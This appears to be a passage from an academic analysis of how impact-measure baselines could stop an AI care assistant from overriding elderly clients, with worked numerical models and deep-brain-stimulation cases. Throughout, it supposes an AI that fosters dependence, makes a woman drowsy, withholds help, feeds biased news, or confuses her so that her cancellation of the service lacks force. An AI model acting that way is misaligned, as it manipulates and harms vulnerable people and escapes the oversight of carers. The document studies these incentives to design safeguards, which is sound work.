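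Offsetting becomes a problem again only if the designer also penalises changes in capacity. Suppose an AI's memory exercises have kept a woman at 80 on a capacity scale when she would otherwise have fallen to 58. A penalty on any difference from the inaction baseline penalises the AI for those 22 points, which it can avoid by letting her capacity decline. Krakovna and colleagues also tested penalties that count only losses. Under such a penalty, the woman's improvement is not penalised, so the AI has no reason to undo it. Counting only losses is easier to justify for capacity than for vases and sushi, because the law already treats having capacity as better than lacking it.

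The stepwise baseline has the same fault when it is used to judge capacity. The consequences are worse, because an AI that slowly makes someone incapable gains authority over her, while an agent that puts a vase on the belt only escapes a penalty.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison for preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows them to him, he comes to believe them and wants more. The AI could score its actions by Bob's preferences on the first day, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. If Bob were already a believer that day, the AI would keep him a believer and would draw him back even if he later lost interest. They call this *lock-in*. The AI could instead score its actions by the preferences Bob would have had at each moment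 without it, which corresponds to the inaction baseline. Bob could then change his mind on his own, but the AI would give up any improvement that only it could bring about.

Lock-in can also happen with capacity. If a hospital switches on an AI for a patient who is delirious after an operation, she lacks capacity on the first day, so the starting-state baseline may let the AI override her long after she has recovered. Carroll and colleagues also found that preferences can shift even when the AI optimises the preferences a person would have had without it, because satisfying a preference can change it. This problem applies less readily to capacity, because permission to override her doesn't give the AI a score that it could raise by changing her capacity.

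### Slow dependence in numbers

An invented example shows how the baselines diverge over time. On the day an AI assistant starts work, a 65-year-old woman scores 100 for capacity to make decisions about her care. She lacks capacity if she scores below 60. (The law has no such scale, and real capacity doesn't fall in a straight line.) Ageing lowers her score by 2 points a year. The assistant offers to handle decisions for her, she accepts, and the lack of practice lowers her score by another 5 points a year.

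After *t* years her actual capacity is 100 − 7*t*, and the inaction baseline is 100 − 2*t*. The stepwise baseline, with one-year steps, is the previous year's actual capacity minus 2 points for ageing, or 105 − 7*t*. Scores cannot fall below 0.

| Year | Actual capacity | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 6 | 58 | 100 | 88 | 63 |
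| 7 | 51 | 100 | 86 | 56 |
| 14 | 2 | 100 | 72 | 7 |
| 21 | 0 | 100 | 58 | 0 |

The current-capacity rule would let the AI override her in year 6, when she actually scores 58. The stepwise baseline is still 63 that year, so the AI has to respect her decision. In year 7 the stepwise baseline is 56 and the AI may override her, even though she would have scored 86 if the AI had never started. The stepwise baseline delays the override by one year. It protects her from sudden harm, such as a changed reminder that makes her drowsy the same day, but not from harm that the AI spreads over many steps.

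Even that one-year delay depends on the length of a step. If the assistant acts daily, leaving out its latest action restores only 5/365 of a point, and the delay shrinks to less than a day. Even with yearly steps, there would be no delay if each year's loss of practice took a year to show. The stepwise baseline would already include last year's harm and would equal her actual capacity, so the rule would be no stricter than the current-capacity rule.

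Inaction rollouts help only partly. In year 6 the assistant could simulate her future from scores of 58 and 63, assuming it takes no further action. Both scores fall by 2 points a year, and the higher one drops below 60 in year 8. The comparison would show that the assistant's latest action took away two years of her capacity. Neither simulation would include the 25 points she lost in the first five years.

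An AI that plans far enough ahead can gain from this. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that it scores her life at home as 4 a year and life in care as 10, and loses 1 for each year in which it encourages dependence. Under the stepwise baseline, it scores 18 points over six years of encouragement and 10 for each later year in care. Its total over ten years is 58, compared with 40 for leaving decisions to her, and it gains whenever it plans over eight years or more. Under the inaction baseline, it loses 6 points over the same six years and gets no permission. Under the stepwise baseline, the woman would lose as much if the AI had no such plan and were only being helpful.

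The inaction baseline protects her from everything the AI does to her capacity, whether quickly or slowly, deliberately or accidentally. It allows an override in year 21, when ageing alone would have brought her to 58. It does not protect her from neglect. If the assistant notices an infection and fails to call a doctor, the baseline includes her delirium, because she would have become delirious if the AI had done nothing.

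Under the starting-state baseline, she scores 100 in year 21 and in every later year. This protects her from the AI, but it also prevents the AI from ever acting for her, even if illness or age reduces her capacity. A designer might try to fix this by recording her capacity again each year. The record for year 7 would then be the 58 she scored at the end of year 6, and the AI could override her that year, as under the stepwise baseline. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about preferences, noting that a person drawn into a new outlook may simply confirm it when asked again.

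A longer window is a possible compromise. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests comparing with inaction over a limited period, so that an agent undoes temporary effects without trying to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing those old changes could hurt other people who may have built their lives around them. In the model, a baseline that leaves out the AI's influence over the last *w* years is 100 − 7*t* + 5*w*. A five-year window allows the override in year 10, and a ten-year window allows it in year 13. Each extra year in the window delays the override by about eight and a half months, so a system could still reach it by waiting longer.

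### When doing nothing is not safe

The inaction baseline also assumes that inaction is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, the agent could spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Lindner and colleagues add that even the inaction baseline fails if the agent takes over from a human driver, since the car is already moving.

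A care system often takes over a job that someone was already doing. Suppose a nurse used to remind a woman to take her medicine, but stopped visiting when the AI was introduced. If inaction means that the AI is installed but silent, nobody reminds her, and within weeks she might be confused enough to score 40. The AI could then override her from the first year, on the grounds that she would have lacked capacity without its reminders. If inaction means that nobody ever switched the AI on, the nurse keeps coming and the woman scores 98. The second meaning is the right one for this purpose, because the nurse stopped visiting as a result of the AI's introduction. Naiff and Goel trace this meaning to earlier work on low-impact AI.

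Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, which they suggest experts could design. Krakovna and colleagues in 2020 wanted it to represent what happens by default, safe or not, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. The two baselines are nearly the same for a woman who would otherwise have had competent care, but they differ for a woman who would have had no care. The default baseline lets the AI act once neglect would have taken her capacity, while the safe baseline, which assumes good care, doesn't let it act even though it did her no harm.

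A *trusted default policy* would replace inaction with a written standard of ordinary care, such as a weekly visit, reminders at fixed times and decisions left to the client. Assessors would no longer have to guess whether this nurse would have stayed. However, whoever writes the standard also sets when the AI may override the client. Suppose ordinary care would take over a few decisions and lower the woman's score by 1 point a year on top of ageing. The baseline would then fall to 58 in year 14 instead of year 21. If the company that sells the assistant persuaded a regulator that ordinary care would lower her score by 4 extra points a year, the baseline would reach 58 in year 7, and she would have no more protection than under the stepwise baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that safe policies take a long time to design and are not always feasible. Policies for judging capacity would also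 have to be designed by someone independent of the AI's operator.

### Switching off today and never having started

Switching the AI off today doesn't establish the baseline, because it doesn't show how the woman would decide if she had never had the assistant. She would then have had years of practice at making her own decisions, whereas now she would have neither that practice nor the assistant's help.

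If somebody switches the assistant off at the end of year 6, when she scores 58, she loses 10 points over the next year because she has to manage bills, appointments and medicines that she no longer understands. After that, she gains 5 points a year from practice, net of ageing, until she reaches the score she would have had if she had never had the AI.

| Year | AI switched off after year 6 | AI never started |
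|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48 | 86 |
| 8 | 53 | 84 |
| 9 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 63 | 80 |
| 13 | 74 | 74 |

An assessor who tested her after a year would conclude that she lacked capacity without the AI, but would reach the opposite conclusion in year 10. In year 7 she would score lower than the 51 she would have scored if the assistant had stayed. A provider could cite that drop as proof that she needs the service, even though the service caused it.

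Withdrawal also makes the stepwise baseline weaker than it looked. In the earlier arithmetic, she loses only 2 points in a year without the AI. If she were already dependent enough in year 6 to lose 10, the stepwise baseline for that year would be 55 instead of 63, and the AI could override her a year earlier. The more she depends on the AI, the worse she does at first without it, and the sooner it can override her under the stepwise baseline.

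*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a formal statistical measure of this difference. Its *skilling effect* compares the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made if they had never had it. A negative value indicates deskilling. In the model, the corresponding gap in capacity is 48 − 86 = −38 points in year 7 and 0 in year 13, so its size depends on when the person is assessed.

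Recovery is itself an assumption, and recent mathematical models of skill differ on it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how a person's skill and the share of tasks she delegates to an AI change over time. Her skill rises with practice and decays with delegation, and she delegates more whenever the AI performs better than she does alone. The two changes reinforce each other, so she ends up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and wholly reliant. With their standard settings, if she starts out exactly as skilled as the AI, delegating slightly more than one third of her tasks at the start leads to reliance, and slightly less leads to independence. The AI can raise her performance at first and still leave her worse off in the long run than if she had never used it.

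If delegation stops for good in this model, skill returns to its maximum from any level above zero. A person who switches the AI off therefore eventually reaches the same skill level as if she had never started using it. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a worse possibility. In that model, once heavy AI use pushes a person's capacity to adapt below a threshold, the capacity keeps falling to zero even after AI use returns to its original level. She recovers only if someone rebuilds her capacity directly, for example through retraining or protected practice, or changes the conditions that govern its decline. If capacity behaved like this, the two comparisons would never give the same result, and no period of withdrawal would be long enough to reveal the inaction baseline.

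Other models fall between these two. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), unaided practice always restores skill, though relearning may become harder after long disuse. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), going back becomes harder the longer a person has relied on AI. All four models concern skill at tasks. The legal test of capacity is less demanding, so a woman who is out of practice with her finances may still be able to understand and weigh a decision about them. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative and do not calibrate it to human behaviour. An assessor therefore can't use the models to work out how long to wait after switching an AI off, but they give good reason not to treat the first few months as conclusive.

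### A comparison that gets harder every year

The inaction baseline protects the woman best, but somebody has to estimate it. Suppose we know only that ageing lowers her capacity by between 1 and 4 points a year. The inaction baseline is then between 96 and 99 in year 1, and the range widens by 3 points each year. In year 7 it is between 72 and 93, which is entirely above the threshold of 60, so the estimate is good enough in the year when the stepwise baseline fails her. In year 11 it is between 56 and 89, so she could have been on either side of the threshold. The stepwise baseline is easier to estimate, with a range that stays 3 points wide, because it starts again each year from her observed capacity and so ignores the years in which the AI did most of its harm.

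Ageing is easier to account for than the events that might have happened without the assistant. Her daughter might have moved in, or she might have joined a lunch club or fallen on the stairs. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small changes have large consequences, a world in which an agent has acted soon looks nothing like one in which it hasn't. They favour comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories. An assessor could then estimate, for example, that 70 per cent of similar women would still have had capacity, without having to know whether her daughter would have moved in or she would have fallen.

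Krakovna and colleagues explain why a probability may not be enough. In their 2020 example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others, so it needs to know what would have happened on this occasion. They make the comparison using the same random events, but admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A permission to override requires the same kind of comparison, because it depends on what would have happened to this particular woman.

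Rollouts into the future have a related problem. If a rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action, the agent can plan a jump but not the landing, as Lindner and colleagues note. Suppose an assistant is helping a woman change medicines and knows that she will be confused for a week, until it arranges a lower dose. An inaction rollout leaves out the lower dose and predicts lasting confusion, so the assistant may avoid a change that would have helped her. Lindner and colleagues would let the simulated agent continue with its own policy. This is risky when judging capacity, because a system that intends to encourage dependence would predict the effects of its next action on the assumption that it keeps encouraging dependence.

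In years when it is unclear whether the woman would have had capacity without the AI, a designer could extend the law's presumption of capacity to the baseline. The AI could then override her only if she would have lacked capacity at every plausible rate of ageing. In the model, this rule fully protects her from the AI's influence. But if her true rate is 2 points a year, she would have lost capacity in year 21, at age 86, and the AI could not act for her until year 41, at age 106.

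## Theory: what to do when actual and baseline capacity disagree

An assessor who has managed to estimate the inaction baseline can judge both whether a woman has capacity now and whether she would have had it if nobody had ever switched the AI on. Under the baseline-capacity rule, the assessor follows the second verdict whenever the two differ. This stops the AI from overriding a woman it has confused, but somebody still has to decide for her. The rule also gives a bad result for anyone the AI has helped.

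### Four combinations

| Capacity in fact | Capacity without the AI | Example | Current-capacity rule | Baseline-capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A healthy client | Her decision stands | Her decision stands |
| No | No | Delirium from an infection | AI may override | AI may override |
| No | Yes | The AI altered her medicine reminders | AI may override | AI may not override |
| Yes | No | The AI explained the choice until she understood it | Her decision stands | AI may override |

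The rules differ only when the verdicts on actual and baseline capacity differ. How often a verdict of incapacity should raise suspicion about the AI's influence depends on the client. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults and 44 per cent of nursing-home residents. If a healthy client loses capacity soon after an AI system starts work, the AI is a plausible cause. A nursing-home resident might well have lacked capacity without the AI, even if it has also harmed her.

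When the AI has made someone incapable of deciding, the baseline-capacity rule rightly forbids the override. But the rule establishes only that the person would have been able to decide without the AI's influence, not what they would have decided. The woman's current answers may not settle that either, since she may agree to the move at breakfast and refuse it at lunch.

When someone is capable only because of the AI, the literal rule is plainly wrong. For example, an 82-year-old with mild memory loss might be able to weigh a move into care only if someone goes through it with her in short sentences over several days, which only the AI has time to do. Suppose the AI does this, and she understands the move and refuses it. The rule then lets the AI override her, because she would have lacked capacity without its help. A patient whose capacity depended on an AI-controlled brain-stimulation device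 would lose her authority in the same way, and the legal duty to support people's decisions would achieve nothing for either of them.

If an AI prompts a woman at every step, an assessor might doubt that she is really deciding for herself. Cobb had a similar doubt about choices made inside a compulsory framework of protection. The assessor's doubt is about the woman's actual capacity, so the assessor should settle it by examining her rather than by imagining her without the AI.

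### Who decides for a woman whom the AI has confused

In the 78-year-old's case, as before, the AI values her life at home at 4 and her life in care at 10, and loses 1 if it degrades her capacity. Let *p* be the probability that she ends up in care if the AI leaves her capacity alone, and *p*′ the probability if the AI degrades it. The AI's expected score is 4 + 6*p* in the first case and 3 + 6*p*′ in the second, so it gains by degrading her capacity whenever *p*′ − *p* is more than 1/6. A good answer therefore has to keep this difference at or below 1/6, whether the AI, a relative or a judge orders the move.

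The simplest answer is to follow her last competent choice. If she refused while she was clear-headed, *p*′ is 0 and the AI gains nothing. Such a choice is also easy to record. The weakness is that the AI can choose when to confuse her, and therefore which choice is her last competent one. Suppose she agrees to move on Monday but would change her mind before moving day with probability *w*. Leaving her alone scores 10 − 6*w*, while confusing her on Monday night makes her agreement final and scores 9, so the AI gains by confusing her if *w* is above one in six. This is a version of the lock-in that Carroll and others found when an AI scores its actions by a person's first-day preferences, but here the AI can also choose the day.

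A second answer is to predict what she would have chosen now if the AI had never acted. If the prediction were perfect, *p*′ would equal *p* and she could still change her mind, at least in theory. In practice, the AI probably holds most of the records anyone would use to make the prediction, and it would gain if those records overstated her willingness to move by more than one in six.

Carroll and colleagues show, for preferences, that even a perfect prediction has a drawback. They define a person's *natural reward evolution* as the probability distribution over the preferences he would have at each moment if the AI always did nothing, and they say an AI influences him if it changes that distribution. In their conspiracy example, Bob rates the AI's first attempt to influence him at −100, but after he becomes a believer, he rates each further attempt at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings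 as they occur, influencing him at each of three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and for any period longer than two steps its best plan is to influence him every time.

They then score the AI by *natural shifts* instead. An action's score at each step is the sum of *P*(θ) × *R*(θ) over all the preferences θ Bob might have. *P*(θ) is the probability that he would have those preferences by that step without the AI, and *R*(θ) is the rating someone with those preferences would give the action. Without the AI, Bob would never have become a believer, so every attempt now scores −100 and the AI leaves him alone.

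The same method fails for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Without the AI, he would never take up poetry, so he would keep his ambition. Because the AI relies on what that hypothetical Derek wants, it pushes the real Derek into poetry and keeps him there, although he rates each step of that life at −10. The method also fails for a reader of clickbait. Clickbait gives him a short burst of pleasure and then makes him distrust everything he is shown, but the AI keeps serving it because its score comes from a hypothetical version of him who never became disillusioned.

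A confused woman could suffer in the same way. With her capacity intact, she would have chosen to stay in her home, which has a gas cooker and steep stairs. That choice would have been reasonable then but may be dangerous now that she is confused. Fogal and Schwan distinguish between respecting someone by deferring to her decision and by treating her in line with her values. Following a prediction of her choice can at best do the second, and her values might include not wanting to live alone if she became confused.

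An independent human could take such things into account. But if he moves more than one in six of the women who come to him confused, the AI again has an incentive to confuse them, since that is enough to take the decision out of their hands. A conscientious person who applies an objective test of best interests to a drowsy woman living alone could easily exceed that rate. To remove the incentive, either the human would have to give her earlier refusal great weight, or the designer would have to score the AI as if she had stayed at home, whatever the human decided. Under the second arrangement, degrading her capacity always scores 3, but this works only if somebody has noticed that the AI was responsible.

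The remaining answer is to restore her capacity and then ask her, which is the only answer that produces an actual decision by a capable person. How practical it is depends on what she has lost. Fogal and Schwan separate a general ability, such as being able to play tennis, from a specific ability, which also needs an adequate opportunity. A drowsy woman has kept her general ability to weigh a move, and may be able to use it again within days of getting her old reminders back. A woman who has let an assistant decide for her for six years has lost part of the general ability. In the earlier model, switching the assistant off at the end of year 6 wouldn't bring her back above the threshold until year 10.

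Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest in *Autonomy by Design* that removing the AI may sometimes be enough to restore a person's competence. They are more worried about changed values, which they think are harder to detect and repair. So even if she fully regains her competence, her answer may differ from the one she would have given without the AI.

If the move can wait, restoring her capacity is clearly the best of the four options, and her last competent choice should stand in the meantime unless it has become dangerous. If a decision can't wait, an independent human should make it, using her earlier choices as the main evidence and a prediction as further evidence. The human should also prefer steps that she can reverse once she recovers, such as two weeks of respite care rather than selling her house.

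### A confused yes and missing help

The baseline-capacity rule treats the drowsy woman as capable. This protects her refusal, but it gives her agreement the same force. An AI that cannot override her can wait until she is less alert and ask again, and the rule would count her nod as valid consent.

If she would never agree while alert, *p* is 0 and *p*′ is the chance that she says yes while drowsy. The AI gains by making her drowsy if *p*′ is above one in six. This is also the condition for it to gain by trying to override her under the current-capacity rule. Asking repeatedly can raise the total chance above one in six even if the chance is low each day. If she has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that she agrees at least once when asked on four days is 18.5 per cent.

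The other loophole concerns help that the AI fails to give. The baseline is a world without the AI, so it includes none of the AI's help, and withholding that help doesn't count against the AI. Suppose that explaining the move to the 82-year-old lowers the AI's score by 0.5 points, and that she will refuse if she understands it. Under the literal baseline-capacity rule, the AI may override her whether or not it helps her, so it scores 9.5 if it helps and 10 if it doesn't.

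### A two-part repair

A natural fix is to consider both actual and baseline capacity. The AI may override a person's decision only if she actually lacks capacity and would also have lacked it without the AI's influence. It may rely on her consent only if she actually has capacity.

This works well for the two women whose cases raised the problem. The 82-year-old who understands the move actually has capacity, so her refusal stands. The drowsy 78-year-old would have had capacity without the AI, so the AI can't override her, and consent she gives while drowsy no longer counts. Degrading her capacity scores 3, as it should, and the AI does better by leaving her alone.

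Carroll and colleagues give a reason why a repair of this kind has to specify more than which verdict takes priority. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants more nudges. Most people would probably side with Bob as he was before the AI influenced him, and at least some would side with Diana as she is afterwards. But the two examples are mathematically identical, so no objective defined on the mathematics alone can give both answers.

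The same two cases arise for capacity, with the confused woman in Bob's place and the woman who has had the move explained to her in Diana's. A rule that always follows the baseline fails the woman who got the explanation, and a rule that always follows actual capacity fails the confused woman. The repair avoids both failures by protecting a woman from being overridden if she is capable on either the actual or the baseline verdict. The designer can do this because people agree on what makes capacity better or worse, which is not true of Bob's preferences.

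The repair makes the problem of withheld help worse, however, because the AI's permission now depends on the 82-year-old's actual capacity, which it did not under the literal rule. This gives the AI a strong reason to keep her from understanding.

| Rule | AI explains the move | AI doesn't explain it | Gain from not explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capacity | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Literal baseline | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
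| Two-part repair | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Two-part repair, baseline with help | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The repair also fails to protect people from active harm by the AI if they have capacity only because it helped them. For example, a woman may be back above the threshold only because of an AI's memory exercises. If the AI then makes her drowsy, she lacks both actual and baseline capacity. This satisfies both conditions, so the AI can override her for a score of 9 instead of 4.

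The last row of the table avoids the problem by comparing the person's actual capacity with what it would be if the AI had done nothing to reduce it and had given her the help it owed her, rather than if the AI had done nothing at all. The 82-year-old would have been capable in that world, so the AI can't override her, whether or not it explains the move. The woman with the memory exercises is protected for the same reason. But somebody has to decide how much help the AI owes. English law requires all practicable help, and an AI that never tires can give far more than a busy nurse could. A demanding standard could leave the AI unable to act for almost anyone, and the operator would have an interest in a lax one.

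Even then, the AI saves half a point by not explaining. It also has a reason to be selective. If it explains the move and she agrees with probability *p*, it scores 3.5 + 6*p*, compared with 4 for leaving her at home without a valid decision, so it gains by explaining only if *p* is above one in twelve. Such an AI would support the clients who seem likely to agree with it and neglect those who seem likely to refuse, even though every consent it collected would be genuine. To prevent this, a designer would have to require the AI to help every client.

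The repair also leaves a gap in the case the designer introduced the baseline to handle. When the AI has confused someone, it may not override her and she can't give valid consent, so nothing changes. That is harmless only if the AI would score higher from a change. Suppose she wants to cancel the service, and the AI scores 0 if she cancels and 4 if she remains a client. If it leaves her alone, she cancels. If it confuses her, her instruction has no force, and it scores 4 − 1 = 3. Under the literal rule, confusing her would not block the cancellation, because she would count as capable.

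One could close the gap by requiring actual capacity for choices that give the AI more power over a person, but not for choices that give it less. A confused woman could then dismiss the AI but could not sign her affairs over to it. Some bioethicists already argue for treating refusals differently. Fogal and Schwan discuss a proposal by Navin and others, who argue for separate kinds of capacity because the usual account misses some patients who should have the authority to refuse treatment. The rule would harm people who are confused for other reasons and dismiss an assistant they need, so a human would have to check on them.

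Carroll and colleagues found a similar bias towards inaction when they tried to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. They call a plan *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have, so that no self can complain that the AI's presence harmed him. Among such plans, their objective picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. But Bob before and after his conversion disagree about everything, so the only unambiguously desirable plan is to do nothing. The same is true for Derek and Diana. The objective leads to inaction in four of their five toy examples, if showing a reader ordinary news counts as inaction. All eight objectives they compare either permit influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be of much use.

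The two-part repair is less restrictive because it requires agreement about one fact rather than about everything a person might want. It also lets the AI act for someone with an infection. But it still relies on the assumption that leaving things alone is the safe course, which is false for a woman who has been made too confused to use her cooker.

### Would a graded measure do better?

All these difficulties arise when we treat capacity as something a person either has or lacks. Fogal and Schwan think that medicine should stop treating it this way. They criticize the standard account in American clinical practice, in which capacity is all-or-nothing and riskier choices require greater abilities.

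Fogal and Schwan describe two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both refuse to have an infected toe amputated. Both are 40 and have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and by stipulation they understand and reason about the choice equally well. Another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill Hansel, because he has other illnesses, but would be treatable in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel's refusal and respect Gretel's. The standard account gives the same result, because it sets a higher threshold for Hansel.

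They object to the explanation. Hansel's decision is no less his own than Gretel's, so a test that fails him isn't measuring autonomy. Doctors who overrule him are being paternalistic, perhaps rightly, but the verdict of incapacity hides this by implying that there was no autonomous decision to respect. The verdict already takes the danger into account, so it is a conclusion about who should decide, not an independent reason for taking the decision away from him. If doctors ignore risk when they judge capacity, they have to treat Hansel and Gretel alike, which Fogal and Schwan think is wrong for one of them wherever the threshold is set.

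An AI system could manipulate a capacity test that depends on risk by changing the risk. To override a woman with slightly impaired abilities, it could leave her abilities alone and let her home become more dangerous, for instance by not reporting a loose stair carpet. The added danger would raise the level of ability required above the level she has. A baseline rule would therefore have to hold both her abilities and the dangers of her choice at their baseline levels.

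Fogal and Schwan would replace the pass-or-fail test of capacity with a graded measure of autonomy, which doctors would weigh against the patient's welfare, her values and other considerations. They allow for a threshold, low enough for most adults to reach, above which her decision always prevails.

Grading the penalty by autonomy does not by itself remove an AI's incentive to make people less autonomous. Suppose the woman's refusal has autonomy *a*, from 0 to 1, and the AI scores 10 − 10*a* for overriding her and 4 for respecting her. At *a* = 1, overriding her scores 0, so the AI does better by respecting her. But if it can lower *a* to 0.4 by giving up 1 point, overriding her scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, which is more than the 4 it would score for respecting her.

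Grading also extends the incentive to people who would already have lost their authority under a gate, because on a graded scale the AI can still reduce whatever authority they have left. With *a* = 0.5, the AI scores 5 if it overrides such a person at once, but 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 if it lowers *a* to 0.2 first. Setting an upper level at which her decision always prevails doesn't help much, since the AI can push her below it.

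The same fix works in both examples. If the designer uses the value that *a* would have had without the AI's interference, the AI loses a point by lowering *a* and gains nothing. The choice between a gate and a scale is therefore separate from the choice of baseline. With the baseline in place, a scale does have one advantage when an assessor can say only that she would probably have been capable. A gate turns a small error into a large one, whereas on a scale a small error in *a* changes the weight of her refusal only slightly. That change may still decide a close case, because she must either move or stay.

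### A capable person whose wishes the AI has changed

An AI can also bring about the decision it favours without affecting the person's capacity. Over several months, it could tell the 78-year-old about every fall in the neighbourhood but never about the neighbours who are managing well. She stays alert, understands the move, weighs it and agrees. She has both actual and baseline capacity, so every version of the rule accepts her consent.

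Philosophers commonly say that autonomy requires more than competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the desires that move a person must also be authentic, or in some sense her own. On some accounts, whether a desire is authentic depends on its history. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes John Christman's version, on which a person is autonomous in relation to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.

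This test settles a case that the capacity test does not. If the woman had noticed how the AI selected its news, she would presumably have objected, so her wish to move fails. If the AI had instead shown her honest figures on falls, she would have had no reason to object, and the same wish would pass. The test also favours the woman who regained her capacity through memory exercises, since most people would welcome such help if they thought about it.

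The clause about what she would have done matters because people often don't notice that they are being influenced. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a biased language model, and many of them shifted towards the model's view. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it.

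However, a history test has trouble with ordinary influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were the same. An AI has to describe the move in some way, and any description may affect her answer. Her attitude to the process is not always a good guide either. Somebody can be glad that she now manages her own money and still hate the drills that taught her to.

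The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation may taint a person's judgments about her own desires as much as the desires themselves. So a woman whose outlook the AI has thoroughly changed might look back on the process and approve of it. One could ask instead whether she would have resisted it with her earlier values, but that raises the baseline problem again, this time for her values.

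*Autonomy and History* summarises a rival theory by Mikhail Valdman, in which a desire is autonomous, whatever its origin, if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. A wish of dubious origin would then count as autonomous if she had since thought it through, although an AI might guide that thinking too. *Autonomy and History* objects that both this theory and those that require a proper origin demand too much, since many autonomous desires lack such an origin, such a decision, or both.

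That objection is serious for anyone who wants the permission to override a decision to depend on the decision's history. If her decisions counted only when they had the right history, an AI could dismiss an inconvenient refusal by finding something wrong with how she came to it, and most people's refusals could be dismissed this way. The test is safer if an assessor can use it to set aside consent that the AI gains from and that its own influence produced, but never to set aside a refusal.

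## Case evidence: medicine and law when an outside influence impairs capacity

Doctors and judges already deal with people whose capacity is affected by an outside influence. Sometimes they can remove the influence and ask the person again, so they don't have to guess what she could have decided without it.

### A patient whose capacity depended on a stimulator

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by passing a current through electrodes in the brain. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic three years after he received the electrodes. He behaved chaotically, thought himself immensely important, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but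 his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

Leentjens (2017) later described what appears to be the same patient. Early on, some stimulation settings helped him move without disturbing his judgment, but as the disease progressed, fewer did, and eventually none. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but reasonably mobile. With the stimulation off, he had the capacity to choose, and he chose to have it on. He went to the ward under a legal committal, in accordance with that choice.

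The baseline-capacity rule would have given a bad result if the man, once manic, had demanded to leave the ward. Doctors who followed the rule literally could not have kept him there, because he would have had capacity without the stimulator. The two-part repair would have given the same result. Yet he had accepted admission to the ward while he was capable, knowing what the stimulator did to him. The rule therefore needs an exception for incapacity that a person has knowingly accepted in advance.

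An AI system could abuse such an exception by persuading people to accept incapacity. The Dutch doctors relied on a choice the man made without the stimulation, and they had no obvious interest in his losing capacity. A care system that scored 6 extra points for moving a client would have such an interest, so someone else would have to obtain the client's agreement.

Philosophers disagree about what such a choice expresses. Richter (2026) reports in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that Kraemer interpreted one patient's decision mainly as a matter of authenticity, while Glannon discussed the case in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relied on a single patient's testimony. A capacity test doesn't have to settle the dispute, because it concerns only whether the man could understand and weigh his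 options.

### Asking the patient twice

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, want doctors to check decisions with the stimulator both on and off. They distinguish between a treatment's *threshold effects*, which give a patient capacity or take it away, and *supra-threshold effects*, which change what she chooses while she still has capacity.

An outside influence can move a person above or below the threshold for decision-making capacity. In one invented case, 52-year-old Margaret has epilepsy, and her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh complex information unless her stimulator is on. Switching it off would be the harmful influence.

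Their other invented patient, Ruth, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that would make her life easier but leave the cancer, or a harder one that would try to remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable, but when it is off, she feels able to cope with them. She has capacity in both states, so a capacity test would not detect the stimulator's effect. Nor would it detect the effect of an AI that frightened the 78-year-old into moving by telling her about every fall in the neighbourhood.

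If a patient with a stimulator appears to lack capacity, Meier and D'Sa would have doctors switch the device to its other state and assess her again. If she has capacity, the doctors would offer to ask her the question again with the device in the other state. If her two answers agree, the doctors need to do nothing more. If they differ, the doctors could follow any of five strategies.

| Strategy | Advantage | Weakness |
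|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual device state | It reflects how she lives most of the time | Her usual state may change after the treatment |
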